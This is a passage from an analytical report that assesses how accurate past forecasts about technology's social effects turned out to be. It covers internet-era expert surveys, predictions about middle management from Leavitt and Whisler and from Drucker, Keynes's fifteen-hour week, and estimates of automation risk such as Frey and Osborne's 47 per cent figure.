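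He might not have been surprised. Etheredge quotes him as saying that if three outcomes had probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, he would predict the third but also predict that he was wrong.

### Predictions about the internet, 1993 to 1995

Book and Frontani, working with students at Elon University, applied Pool's method to the internet. They collected 244 predictions, mostly from 1993 to 1995, from sources that included *The New York Times*, *Wired* and Nicholas Negroponte's book *Being Digital* (1995). The mix of prediction types did not differ significantly from Pool's telephone sample, although the internet predictions tended to be more about uses and less about changes in society.

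They did not grade the predictions as right or wrong, because the wording of most made them "impossible to measure". Few had a date more precise than "in the years ahead". The clearest exceptions were about the number of users:

- In 1992 Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, predicted 100 million American users by the end of the decade. The actual number in 1999 was about 100 million.
- Two years later Cerf predicted 300 million users worldwide by the same date. There were about 280 million in 1999 and 400 million in 2000.
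- Negroponte guessed that a billion people would be connected by 2000. That took until about 2005.

Cerf went on to say in his first forecast that this reach "has got to change the way we think about our world". His precise claim about the number of users turned out to be right, but no evidence could prove the rest of the sentence wrong.

Specific social predictions were often about schools. Daniel Max, a computer specialist in London, wrote that there would be "no teachers, the controllers of information". Jacques Leslie, a journalist, expected computer networks to enter schools like a Trojan horse and rearrange the classrooms. By 2005 almost every American public school classroom was online, but the schools still had teachers.

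Book and Frontani also looked for important developments that the predictions had missed. Forecasters expected people to email family and friends, but nobody in the sample predicted the financial crisis of the US Postal Service or the boom in parcel delivery, and hardly anyone mentioned advertising. Forecasters in the telephone era had said that the post office would lose business, but American mail volume grew for most of the twentieth century. In the 1990s, when email was about to take letters from the post office, the forecasters in this sample overlooked that effect.

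Even so, Book and Frontani concluded that the successful predictions "far outweigh" the omissions. They did not grade the predictions, so this is an impression, and half of their examples of success, such as buying books and airline tickets online, are uses of the internet rather than institutional changes.

### The 2004 survey about 2014

The next project was much larger. Janna Quitney Anderson and her students at Elon University gathered more than 4,000 predictions that more than 1,000 people made from 1990 to 1995. The collection includes opposing views of electronic democracy. In 1994 the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin warned that its advocates were confusing a flood of information with "reflective political exchange". In 1995 the former television executive Lawrence Grossman argued that new media were giving citizens a more direct role in government.

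Some of these predictions inspired a survey about the next ten years. *The Future of the Internet* (Fox, Anderson and Rainie, 2005) reports the answers of 1,286 people. The organisers emailed the invitation to a list of experts and asked them to forward it. About half of the respondents had been online before 1993. They could agree with each statement, disagree with it, challenge it or leave it blank. The sample wasn't random, so the percentages describe only the people who replied.

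| Statement about 2014 | Agreed | Disagreed or challenged | Outcome by 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most students will spend part of the school day in virtual classes, grouped online by interests and skills | 57% | 27% | Miss |
| The internet will enlarge people's social networks far beyond what was usual, which will increase trust in society | 39% | 47% | Networks probably grew, but trust did not |
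| Most people will use the internet to filter out opposing political views, which will deepen polarisation | 32% | 50% | Polarisation deepened, but the stated cause is doubtful |
| Security problems will be solved, more than half of American votes will be cast online, and turnout will rise | 32% | 50% | Miss on all three |

In 2014, only small groups of American voters, mainly soldiers and citizens abroad, could return a ballot electronically, and turnout in that year's congressional elections was the lowest since 1942. Half of the respondents had rejected this forecast, with good reason, because earlier in 2004 the Pentagon had cancelled a trial of internet voting after computer scientists warned that it was not secure.

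The respondents did worse on schools. In 2014 only a small minority of American schoolchildren took any online classes, while about 28 per cent of American college students took at least one course at a distance. Most pupils moved online in 2020, but because of a pandemic, and usually with their own class and teacher. When Fox and colleagues asked the respondents what had surprised them about the previous decade, they were startled that schools had changed so little. They still rated education second out of eleven institutions for the amount of change the internet would bring in the next ten years.

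The statement about trust predicted that people would be connected to more acquaintances and that trust would rise. Facebook, which opened in 2004, had more than a billion users by the end of 2014, so people were certainly connected to more acquaintances. But about a third of Americans said in the mid-2000s that most people can be trusted, and the share was no higher in 2014. Pew Research Center and Elon University (2020) later found experts worried that misinformation was eroding trust in public institutions. This is opinion rather than measurement, and it concerns institutions more than other people, but it shows how much the mood had changed.

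The majority was too sceptical of the forecast that political opinion would polarise. In national polls, the share of Americans with consistently liberal or conservative views rose from 11 per cent in 2004 to 21 per cent in 2014. But the economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2017 that polarisation had grown most among older Americans, who used the internet least. The forecast was right, but the internet may not have been the main reason. Someone who used the forecast to choose a remedy, such as regulating search engines, could have been badly misled.

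This part of the survey had no statement about news, but respondents rated from 1 to 10 how much the internet would change it. A third of them gave it a 10, and its average of 8.46 was the highest of the eleven institutions. Religion had the lowest, at 4.69. American newspapers then lost more than half of their advertising revenue between 2005 and 2014, so the experts were right to rate news highly. But the forecast was easy to get right, because the scale measured the amount of change and not its direction, so a large improvement in newspapers' fortunes would also have confirmed it.

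These results do not show that the experts predicted technology better than its social effects. Just over half agreed that 90 per cent of Americans would have fast internet connections at home by 2014, but the actual figure was about 70 per cent. Two-thirds expected at least one devastating attack on the internet or the power grid. *Predictions Ten Years Later*, on the industry blog POTs and PANs, counts this as a miss too. Both forecasts depended on more than engineering, since households had to pay for the connections and somebody had to carry out the attack.

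Agreement with a statement is also an imperfect measure of what an expert believed. The Pew Research Center acknowledged that some statements contained several claims and that respondents often agreed with one but not another. According to Elon University, the organisers combined claims on purpose to provoke discussion. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it means we can't tell whether the 39 per cent who agreed with the statement about social networks expected trust to rise.

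### The forecasts for 2020

In later rounds the organisers asked about 2020, and in December of that year *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020) reviewed eight of the forecasts. The one most clearly about institutions dates from 2005–06, when 72 per cent of respondents agreed that the internet would make governments, businesses and other mainstream organisations significantly more efficient and responsive by 2020.

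Vogels and colleagues describe the public as having conflicted views on how responsive organisations had become. Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher they interviewed, was surprised by how slowly change had come. He now saw it as a process of 20 or 30 years and expected to wait another ten for clear results. He may be right, but a forecast can't be proved wrong if its deadline is extended each time it passes.

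The same report shows that a forecast's apparent accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of measure. In 2007–08, 56 per cent of respondents rejected the statement that by 2020 social tolerance would have advanced significantly, largely because of the internet. Vogels and colleagues present this pessimism as justified and quote a respondent who found polarisation in 2020 even worse than she had expected. But American support for same-sex marriage rose from 40 to 67 per cent between 2008 and 2020. Tolerance of political opponents fell while tolerance of gay couples rose, and the statement did not specify which kind of tolerance it covered.

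The futurist Jamais Cascio gave Vogels and colleagues a different explanation for his own mistake. He had expected the internet to affect people's intelligence but missed its effect on their emotions, because he thought of it as a way to find information. People turned out to use it largely to interact with one another.

### More steps that can fail

One explanation for the weaker record of social forecasts is that they contain more of the four claims, so more can go wrong.

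Caslon Analytics' *Digital Environment guide* gives an extreme case, quoting Daniel Bell on a 1946 book about aviation by William Ogburn, the leading sociologist of social change. Ogburn had seen families put off having a child to afford a car, and he predicted that private flying would slightly reduce births because some families would do the same for an aeroplane. For this to happen, aeroplanes had to become cheap, ordinary families had to buy them, and the money had to come out of the budget for children rather than, say, holidays. Few families ever bought an aeroplane, so the predicted effect on births did not follow.

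Even fairly likely extra steps could produce the gap found for the science-fiction writers. Their capability predictions came true 51 per cent of the time, and their predictions about the economy and culture 35 per cent. If the technologies behind the second group also arrived 51 per cent of the time, one further step with a 69 per cent chance would account for the difference, because 0.51 × 0.69 = 0.35. This calculation is rough, since those technologies may have been easier, in which case the further step must have failed more often.

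But this can't be the full explanation, because some forecasts failed after every technical step had succeeded. For example, schools had the computers and the connections by 2014, and the world telephone system exists.

### People and organisations respond

Predictions about the telephone don't change how its materials behave, but police chiefs, teachers and burglars adapt the technology to suit their own interests.

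*The early use of police and fire alarms* (Bachmann, 2015) describes how, in 1881, Chicago installed street telephone boxes with direct lines to police stations. Reformers imagined a public that could summon an officer at any moment, but the boxes had locks to limit public access and discourage false alarms.

*How the Public Became the Caller*, a study of American policing from 1880 to 1970, describes how police leaders and reformers in the middle decades of the twentieth century changed who had the authority to send officers out by choosing how to build telephones and radios into police work. Today anyone with a telephone can call the police, who respond to a huge range of problems. The telephone contributed to a major institutional change, but not the one that the forecast about crime described.

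Institutions differ in whether they can refuse a change. Newspapers could not stop readers and advertisers from leaving. But internet voting needed approval from election officials and virtual classes needed it from schools, and both officials and schools had reasons to refuse. This difference fits the results for 2014, but four or five cases are too few to establish a rule.

Agre (2002), writing on the internet and politics, contrasts two models of how technology affects institutions. In the reinforcement model, the people who already control an organisation decide how it uses a technology, and do so in ways that strengthen their position. In the amplification model, the technology gives more force to whatever people were already trying to do. In both, a forecaster needs to know a lot about who wants what in the institution, and a specialist in the technology may know very little about that.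 If this is right, we would expect technical expertise to barely help forecasters, as Wise found.

### Effects that run both ways

Many technologies push an institution in opposite directions. The telephone let people discuss their affairs without putting them in writing, but operators and neighbours on a shared line could listen in. It helped firms concentrate in skyscrapers, which would otherwise have needed many messenger boys and lifts to carry them, but it also helped people move to the suburbs.

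Forecasters often saw competing effects and could not tell which would be stronger. Robert Kraut, a psychologist who studied how 50 families used the internet, saw in 1995 that it was helping people both stick to their existing interests and find new ones. "We don't know which is going to be dominant," he said.

When a technology's opposing effects are nearly equal, small errors in estimating them can reverse the forecast of its overall effect. As an invented example, suppose telephones prevent 1,000 burglaries a year in a city and help thieves commit 900 others, for a net reduction of 100. An error of 10 per cent in each number would be very good by the standards of long-range forecasting. But a forecaster who underestimates the first by that much and overestimates the second by that much gets 900 and 990, and predicts 90 more burglaries.

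In another essay, Agre argues that people should be very sceptical of any single verdict on the internet's effect on society, because rival groups are all using it for their own purposes. This suggests that forecasters should predict the separate effects but not the net effect. People who predicted that the telephone would help both police and criminals met that standard, but their forecasts would have been little use to a mayor deciding how many officers to hire.

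### Wording that makes forecasts harder to score

The last explanation is that social forecasts are vaguer, not less accurate. Vagueness can distort the comparison in either direction. If evaluators drop every forecast they can't judge, the remaining social forecasts will be those with dates, numbers or drastic claims, such as a school without teachers. These are the most likely to be wrong, so the gap will look too large. Giving vague forecasts partial credit, as in Japan, will make it look too small.

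Some forecasts, however, failed for reasons other than their wording. The forecasts that Americans would cast most of their votes online and that most students would spend part of the day in virtual classes were clear enough to check, and both were wrong. Carty's forecast of peace would have been easier to score if it had been worded more carefully, but it still would not have come true.

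## What became of the forecasts that computers would remake firms and jobs?

Most of the social forecasts about the telephone and the internet were a sentence or two long, and few people revisited them. Two American professors, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler, made a fuller forecast about the large firm in "Management in the 1980's", published in Harvard Business Review in 1958. Management writers have argued about it ever since. The article used the then unfamiliar name "information technology" for fast computers, mathematical methods of making decisions, and programs that would imitate higher-level thinking. Leavitt and Whisler thought this technology would thin out middle management and return decisions to top managers within about thirty years.

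When forecasters predicted that computers would centralize decisions and reduce the number of middle managers, growing American firms were pushing decisions down to their divisions, hiring middle managers in large numbers, and using their first computers for routine clerical work.

### What Leavitt and Whisler predicted

Leavitt and Whisler drew an analogy with the early twentieth century, when industrial engineers took the planning of work away from factory hands by timing each task and prescribing one way to do it. They expected specialists with computers to do the same to middle managers, who would end up following rules programmed by others. They compared the future company to a football balanced on the point of a church bell, with top managers and their researchers in the ball and everybody else in the bell.

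The table rates their main claims by the situation in the late 1980s.

| Claim | What had happened | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed rules take over many of middle managers' decisions | Computers reordered stock and scored loan applications, but most middle managers kept a good deal of discretion | Partly realised |
| Middle management shrinks, as some jobs lose status and others move up into top management | Many large firms cut middle managers, but the number of managers in the whole economy grew | Partly realised |
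| Large firms recentralise | Headquarters could monitor operations more closely, but many firms also let line managers decide more | Partly realised |
| Top managers do more of the innovating and planning | Nobody measured this over the whole period | Can't be judged |
| The line between top and middle managers becomes harder to cross | Large firms still promoted most of their top managers from within | Not realised |
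| Staff specialists gain power | Computer specialists multiplied, but firms also cut headquarters staff | Partly realised |

None of the six claims clearly came true in full, but four of the five that can be judged would pass under the generous rule used to reach Japan's 70 per cent.

Later writers also made the forecast more drastic than it was. Crowston and Malone (1987), in *Information Technology and Work Organization*, trace three decades of speculation back to Leavitt and Whisler's prediction of the "demise" of middle management. Rockart and Short (1988), in *Information Technology and the New Organization*, describe the forecast as a restructuring that would ultimately eliminate middle management, although they add that the managers would move up or down the hierarchy. Leavitt and Whisler had written about that movement, and a forecast that managers will be reorganised is much harder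 to refute than one that they will disappear.

### Disproved by the 1970s, visionary in 1988

Peter Drucker, the best-known management writer of the time, considered the matter settled by the early 1970s. In *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*, he recalled experts saying that middle management would disappear by 1980, with all decisions made by computers or top managers. "Very few predictions have been disproven so fast and so completely," he wrote. A boom in middle management had begun just as the predictions were getting the most publicity, and it lasted twenty years. Drucker did not name the experts, so he may have meant others besides Leavitt and Whisler.

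In November 1988 Lynda Applegate, James Cash and Quinn Mills of Harvard Business School reached the opposite verdict, calling the forecast "downright visionary" in the journal that had published it. Companies had been cutting layers of management, and by one estimate had shed more than a million managers and staff professionals since 1979. Applegate and her colleagues found that Leavitt and Whisler had missed one important development, which was that small computers would let a company tighten central control and leave more decisions to line managers at the same time.

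Economy-wide figures fit neither verdict. The table uses shares from the Economic Policy Institute's *Occupational Employment Trends, 1959–2007*.

| Year | Managers' share of US employment | Stage in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 9.4% | Just after Leavitt and Whisler's article |
| 1969 | 8.7% | A few years before Drucker's dismissal |
| 1979 | 10.0% | Start of the cuts that impressed Applegate and her colleagues |
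| 1989 | 12.0% | Just after their reassessment |
| 1999 | 14.3% | |
| 2007 | 14.6% | |

Managers' share fell during the decade when Drucker thought the forecast had failed, but rose during the decade when Applegate and her colleagues thought it had come true.

The fall in the 1960s is misleading, because the census counted corner-shop owners as managers. Chains replaced many of these shops, and the number of self-employed managers in the largest category fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 1970. The number of salaried managers, the group Leavitt and Whisler were writing about, rose, as Drucker had predicted.

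The rise in the 1980s is harder to explain away. Total employment grew by nearly a fifth during that decade, so as managers' share rose from 10 to 12 per cent, their number grew by about 40 per cent, or some four million people. The million job losses that Applegate and her colleagues mention are a gross figure for shrinking companies. Other companies were hiring, and some people who lost their jobs presumably found similar ones elsewhere.

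The two verdicts differ partly because they rest on different evidence. Drucker looked at the growth of a whole occupational group, and judged a forecast for 1980 several years before that date. Applegate and her colleagues looked at large companies during a wave of layoffs, when the forecast was easy to recognise in the news. They would have found much less to impress them if they had reread the article in 1978.

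### Did computers cause the cuts?

The forecast was partly about cause, so it was right only if information technology brought about the thinning of management. Applegate and her colleagues offer weak evidence that it did. In their first example, a large oil company cut its management by 40 per cent, and its president asked for a better computer system within weeks of the cuts. The system made the smaller hierarchy workable by doing work that scores of analysts and mid-level managers had done, but the company had already decided to shrink its management.

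Foreign competition is a rival explanation for the flattening of firms. Guadalupe and Wulf (2010), in *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition*, followed the hierarchies of large American firms from 1986 to 1999 and used trade liberalisation as a natural experiment. They found that competition caused firms to remove positions between the chief executive and the division managers, and to have more people report directly to the chief executive. Computers may still have determined how far a firm under pressure could flatten its hierarchy. But predicting in 1958 when middle managers would be at risk required forecasting trade as well as technology.

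Rajan and Wulf's *The Flattening Firm* (2006) found that firms did become flatter at the top, using data on job descriptions, reporting lines and pay in over 300 large American firms. Flattening can centralise power as well as move it to lower levels. As chief executives removed the deputies between themselves and the divisions, they added heads of functions such as finance and technology, who took over decisions that the divisions used to make. On this evidence, Leavitt and Whisler's claim about recentralisation was somewhat more accurate in the 1990s than at their own deadline.

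Academic researchers had not settled the question by 1988 either. Rockart and Short reviewed the studies that followed Leavitt and Whisler's article. Some researchers had concluded that computers would centralise organisations, others that they would decentralise them, and others that they could do either depending on circumstances. Rockart and Short found no conclusion that applied generally. Their review appeared two months before Applegate and her colleagues praised the forecast.

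### Two forecasts from 1988

Drucker (1988), in *The Coming of the New Organization*, predicted that in twenty years the typical large business would have fewer than half the levels of management and no more than a third of the managers. This is unusually precise for a narrative forecast, with a deadline, two numbers and a defined subject.

It was also close to the forecast Drucker had dismissed fifteen years earlier. He knew that middle management had kept growing since then, and in *Slimming Management's Midriff*, a chapter of his 1986 book *The Frontiers of Management*, he wrote that in many companies it had been growing three or four times faster than sales.

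Drucker gave three reasons for expecting a reversal:

- Employment was shifting to knowledge workers, who resist a chain of command modelled on the army.
- Large firms had to innovate more.
- Above all, information technology would expose layers of management that neither made decisions nor led anyone, and served only as relays for information.

Drucker's main evidence for the third reason was a large defence contractor that had asked what information its top managers needed and where it came from. It found that perhaps six of its 14 layers of management existed only because nobody had asked these questions before. Removing all six would have left eight layers, more than half the original number, so even his best example fell short of the forecast.

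Drucker's models for the future firm were the hospital, the symphony orchestra and the British administration of India, which ran the subcontinent with never more than 1,000 civil servants and, he said, no middle management. But those 1,000 were the top of a much larger administration, in which Indian officials and clerks collected the taxes and kept the records. An orchestra whose members all play from the same score also has less to coordinate than a firm that makes many products. Drucker saw this difference, and wrote that a business has no score except the one it writes as it plays.

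The target year was 2008. In McKinsey's *Author Talks*, the management writer Michele Zanini called the forecast sensible but wrong. Most of the figures support that view:

- Hamel and Zanini, in *Bureaucracy*, found that the number of American managers, supervisors and support staff nearly doubled after 1983, while employment in other occupations grew by less than 40 per cent. A Harvard Business Review note, reprinted as Dawn's *Rise of the managers* (2016), puts the increase at 90 per cent between 1983 and 2014.
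- FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), a data series published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis, shows 10.0 million full-time salaried managers in 2000, 11.2 million in 2008 and 15.6 million in 2025.
- The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status* (2026) has 21.2 million people in management occupations in the third quarter of 2026, including part-timers and many of the self-employed. That is 13 per cent of everyone in work.

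These are national totals, whereas Drucker's forecast was about the typical large business, so small firms could in principle have hired all the extra managers. But Hamel and Zanini also report that the share of private-sector employees in organisations with more than 500 staff rose from 47 to 51.6 per cent in the two decades after 1993. Large firms are very unlikely to have cut two-thirds of their managers while their share of employment grew and the number of managers in the country rose so quickly.

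Some of the increase comes from relabelling jobs. Business Report's *Where did all the supervisors go?*, which summarises an analysis by The Washington Post, notes that the number of supervisors has fallen since about 2000 while manager titles have multiplied. Employers have given the manager title to jobs whose pay and duties hardly changed, partly to avoid paying overtime. The FRED series is therefore a poor guide to how many people manage others. Relabelling can't explain much of Hamel and Zanini's figure, though, because they counted supervisors and managers together.

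Drucker's claim about levels did better than his claim about managers. Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, used the online CVs of millions of employees to reconstruct the hierarchies of over 3,100 listed American firms, inferring the ranking of jobs from the moves people made between them. The average firm had ten layers between 2016 and 2023, and hierarchies became flatter in that period. Drucker was probably right that the number of levels would fall, but the size of the fall since he wrote in 1988 is unknown, because nobody has a comparable count for that year and the ten layers include some made up of people who manage nobody.

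Ewens and Giroud also describe a theory that helps explain why easier access to information did not eliminate middle managers. In this theory, managers solve the problems that the people below them can't. Better information technology lets those people solve more problems themselves, so the firm needs fewer layers of management. Growth in demand has the opposite effect, because a larger firm gains more from having specialists at each level. Ewens and Giroud found both effects. Drug companies added layers after the Covid-19 pandemic raised demand for their products, and companies that adopted artificial intelligence removed some. A forecaster who considers only the technology therefore leaves out the opposing effect of demand, as many forecasters of the telephone's effects did.

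Applegate, Cash and Mills wrote that making another round of predictions would be too passive, but they still made many. They correctly predicted desktop computers as powerful as the supercomputers of 1988, chips with more than a billion elements instead of a million, and book-sized machines that could handle mail and video meetings. They also expected "expert systems", programs containing a specialist's rules, to become routine, but that approach faded in the 1990s.

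They were much less accurate about the organisations that would use the equipment. They predicted that companies would need fewer managers, that management would be a part-time job with rotating leaders, and that hardly any jobs below the top would consist solely of overseeing others. They hedged by writing that "some companies" would choose this form. Some have, so the claim is true, but it would have been a poor guide for someone planning a management career in 1988.

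### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

Other forecasts concern how much work there will be rather than how people organise it. The most famous of these predates the computer. In "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that in a hundred years living standards in the advanced countries would be between four and eight times as high, and that a three-hour shift or a fifteen-hour week would satisfy most people's need to work.

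The growth forecast looks bold but needed only a modest assumption. An economy that grows at rate g for a hundred years becomes (1 + g)¹⁰⁰ times as large:

- At 1.4 per cent a year, it becomes 1.014¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4 times as large.
- At 2.1 per cent a year, it becomes 1.021¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8 times as large.

Keynes's forecast required income per person to grow by about 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. He was writing at the start of the Great Depression, when many people thought progress was over, and he assumed that there would be no important wars. Despite the Second World War, income per person in both Britain and the United States is already within the range he forecast.

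Keynes's forecast of a 15-hour week by 2030 will almost certainly fail. The normal full-time week was a little under 50 hours when he wrote. American employees now average about 34 hours a week, including part-timers. Even in Germany, where hours are among the shortest in the world, the average worker works about 1,340 hours a year, or 26 a week.

People could have worked the fifteen-hour week Keynes predicted and still had more income than in 1930. If income per person has risen sixfold since then and the average week is 34 hours, fifteen hours at current output per hour would provide 6 × 15/34 ≈ 2.6 times the income of 1930. Instead, people preferred, or had to accept, far more income and somewhat more leisure. Keynes had considered why this might happen. He distinguished absolute needs, which people can satisfy, from the desire to feel superior to others, which may be insatiable, but he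 expected absolute needs to matter more.

Rules also kept working hours from falling as far as Keynes forecast. An individual employee can rarely choose to work fifteen hours for proportionately less pay, because employers design jobs around a standard week. In the United States, a 1938 law requiring extra pay for overtime soon set that standard at 40 hours. The cereal maker Kellogg's introduced a six-hour day at its Michigan factory in 1930, and some departments kept it until 1985, but such schedules remained rare. This part of the forecast depended on employers, unions and legislators changing the working week. The economic growth that Keynes correctly predicted made this possible but didn't give them enough reason to do it.

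Keynes's forecast looks more accurate if hours are counted over a lifetime. People now start work later, take longer holidays and spend many more years in retirement, so the share of adult life spent at work has fallen by more than weekly hours have. But Keynes wrote about shorter shifts and weeks, and retirement at 65 is a very different institution from a three-hour day.

### The automation alarm of the 1960s

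Keynes thought that "technological unemployment", his term for machines displacing workers faster than the economy could find them new work, would be temporary. Thirty years later many Americans feared that it would be permanent. In 1962 President Kennedy said the major domestic challenge of the decade was to maintain full employment while automation was replacing men. In 1964 a committee that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". It warned that computers combined with self-regulating machines would produce almost unlimited output with less and less human labour. The committee wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income, because too little would reach people through jobs. The same year, RAND's automation panel forecast that office automation would displace a quarter of the workforce.

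Unemployment fell from 6.7 per cent in 1961 to 3.8 per cent in 1966, and a national commission that Congress had set up to study the problem reported that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". The commission blamed the earlier unemployment mainly on slow growth in demand.

Most forecasters in this record were better at predicting machines than at predicting their effects. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, was an exception. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which was wrong by decades. But he also dismissed the fear of mass unemployment as a bogeyman, and he was right about that. He reasoned about employment as an economist instead of simply inferring it from his expectations about machines.

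The alarmists were right that particular occupations were under pressure. Telephone operators declined as a share of American employment after 1950, secretaries and bookkeepers after 1970, bank tellers after 1980 and cashiers after 1990. Office and administrative jobs fell from a peak of 18.6 per cent of employment around 1969 to 14.2 per cent in 2007, according to the Economic Policy Institute. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which groups occupations slightly differently, puts them at 10 per cent in 2026. Machine operators, assemblers and labourers fell from 26.2 per cent of employment in 1959 to 12 per cent in 2007, partly because of imports.

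These changes took half a century, and other work grew as they happened. The mix of American occupations also changed relatively slowly in the computer age. In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2025) found that the years from 1990 to 2017 were less disruptive than any earlier period they measured, going back to 1880. They suspect that the pace has picked up since. Retail sales employment, for example, fell by 25 per cent in a decade, probably because of online shopping.

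### Forty-seven per cent of jobs

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford produced the best-known modern estimate in "The Future of Employment" (2013). They concluded that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". Newspapers and governments around the world repeated the number, often as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

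Frey and Osborne worked in four steps:

1. They took official descriptions of 702 occupations, which cover almost all American jobs.
2. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these by hand as automatable or not. The question was whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the occupation's tasks, given enough data.
3. They chose nine measured characteristics of each occupation that correspond to things computers found difficult, such as finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others.
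4. They trained a statistical model to predict the labels from the nine characteristics, and used it to give every occupation a probability between 0 and 1.

Occupations with an estimated probability of automation above 0.7 counted as high risk, and they employed 47 per cent of workers. Medium-risk occupations employed 19 per cent and low-risk ones 33 per cent. When Frey and Osborne tested the model on labelled occupations it had not seen, it ranked one labelled automatable above one labelled non-automatable about 89 per cent of the time. This shows that the model had learned the researchers' judgements, but not that those judgements were right.

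The first objection was that the forecast assessed whole occupations rather than the tasks of individual workers. Bookkeepers may spend much of the day entering figures, which a computer can do, but some also chase late payers and advise the owner. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used survey data on what individual workers do, and estimated that only 9 per cent of jobs in 21 rich countries were highly automatable. Both estimates concerned much the same technology, so the gap between 47 and 9 per cent comes from different assumptions about jobs.

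In 2021 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compared risk estimates with employment growth in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019, using its own refinement of Frey and Osborne's measure. Employment grew in every country, and it grew no more slowly in countries with more jobs at risk. Within countries, however, it grew by only about 6 per cent in the riskiest occupations, compared with about 18 per cent in the safest. The measure was therefore useful for ranking occupations by employment growth, although even the riskiest group grew overall.

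Michael Handel examined American occupations often cited as threatened by robots and artificial intelligence in a 2022 article in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' Monthly Labor Review. He found little sign that job losses had generally accelerated or that earlier trends had changed with the recent advances. Occupations that were shrinking had mostly been shrinking already. Part of his evidence was the Bureau's employment projections for the 2020s, which are also forecasts and may turn out to be wrong.

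A few occupations show how well Frey and Osborne's probabilities match later employment. Except for retail, the changes in employment are approximate and come from American payroll surveys in 2013 and 2023.

| Occupation | Probability of computerisation (2013) | Change in jobs over about a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | Down by more than half |
| Bank tellers | 0.98 | Down by about a third |
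| Accountants and auditors | 0.94 | Up by about a fifth |
| Retail salespersons | 0.92 | Down by about a quarter for retail sales as a whole, according to Deming and colleagues |
| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 | Up by more than a quarter |
| Registered nurses | 0.009 | Up by about a fifth |

This selection is not random. Outcomes for occupations given a high probability of automation ranged from collapse to rapid growth. Accountants gained work partly because software made their services cheaper and more complicated tax work feasible. Truck drivers gained work because technology that could drive a truck in a test still could not replace the driver on most routes.

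Frey and Osborne have replied that critics are testing a claim they never made. They estimated which jobs computers could technically do, and wrote in the 2013 paper that they made no attempt to estimate how many would actually be automated, which depends on wages, regulation, public resistance and the cost of the equipment. Given that disclaimer, the reply is fair, and anyone who read the 47 per cent figure as a forecast of unemployment added the claims about adoption and institutions themselves.

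Frey and Osborne's estimate was about technical feasibility, so a count of jobs can neither confirm nor refute it. Testing it would mean giving the equipment of the 2020s the full range of tasks in a sample of the 702 occupations, and nobody has done this for the whole list. The time limit is also loose, since "perhaps a decade or two" runs to about 2033. A government could not use the estimate alone to decide how many people to retrain, because that depended on how fast employers would adopt the equipment and whether they would then cut jobs. Frey and Osborne deliberately left both questions open.

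## What became of the forecasts about schools, offices, payments and health care?

Unlike Frey and Osborne, many forecasters predicted outright that a technology would transform an institution or replace part of it. Thomas Edison expected film to replace textbooks in schools. Computers were supposed to rid offices of paper and shops of cash, and online courses were supposed to close universities. Writers keep retelling these forecasts because they failed visibly, so the cases here can show how such forecasts go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often they succeed.

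### Edison's films and the textbook

In July 1913 Edison told a trade paper that books would "soon be obsolete in the public schools" and that the school system would change completely within ten years. *Thomas Edison's Education Predictions* (2025), a collection of his statements, includes later versions of the forecast with later dates. In 1922 he expected film to supplant textbooks largely or entirely "in a few years". In 1925 he predicted that in ten years textbooks, as the main medium of teaching, would be as obsolete as the horse and carriage.

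Edison had a commercial interest in his forecast. In 1911 he planned to rent sets of films to schools for eight dollars a week, and pointed out that a school couldn't hire much of a teacher for that. In 1912 he had a list of about 4,000 subjects to film. Some teachers were unimpressed at the time, and The Educational Screen, a magazine about classroom film, later called his forecast a "pompous absurdity".

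The projector worked, so the capability claim was sound, but schools also needed suitable films. *A Report to educators on teaching films survey* (1948) includes the complaint that there were still too few films that teachers respected, and that schools needed hundreds more. In *Teachers and Machines*, the historian Cuban describes teachers' acceptance of classroom technology as very slow and limited. The adoption claim therefore failed first, and the claim of complete change in schools depended on it. Edison blamed educators, who he said had "failed to respond". Teachers now show videos very often, but mostly alongside written material, whereas Edison predicted in 1925 that print would be the supplement.

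### The Horizon Reports

The Horizon Reports forecast classroom technology every year, so they are easier to evaluate than one inventor's interviews. A panel of experts used a version of the Delphi method to choose six technologies likely to influence teaching, two within a year, two within two or three years, and two within four or five.

Sergio Martin and colleagues judged 37 per cent of the forecasts about schools from 2004 to 2010 accurate or only slightly late. The same method gives 41 per cent for the 42 forecasts in the school reports from 2011 to 2017. It measures a technology's influence by the number of academic publications about it, adjusted for the growth of education research as a whole. This choice is understandable because there is little good data on what schools buy and use, but researchers can write a great deal about a technology that few teachers use.

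Gamification, the addition of points and levels to ordinary lessons, shows how much this matters. The adjusted number of publications about it rose by 2,687 per cent between 2011 and 2018, so by this measure the reports underestimated the influence of games. Yet EDUCAUSE's *Horizon Report* (2019), the higher-education edition, discussed games in a new section called "Fail or Scale". Young (2019), in *New ‘Horizon Report’ Looks Back on What Past Predictions Got Wrong*, says the 2012 forecast that games would be a major force within three years was clearly wrong. The two evaluations differ partly because one covers schools and the other universities, but mainly because researchers' interest grew while teachers' interest faded.

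Bryan Alexander, the futurist who wrote the essay on games, blamed shrinking budgets after the 2008 financial crisis and the difficulty of fitting games to courses. A simulation of Israeli–Palestinian politics suits a class on that subject and few others, so each teacher has to find, test and introduce games separately. Edison's films were also hard to fit to courses.

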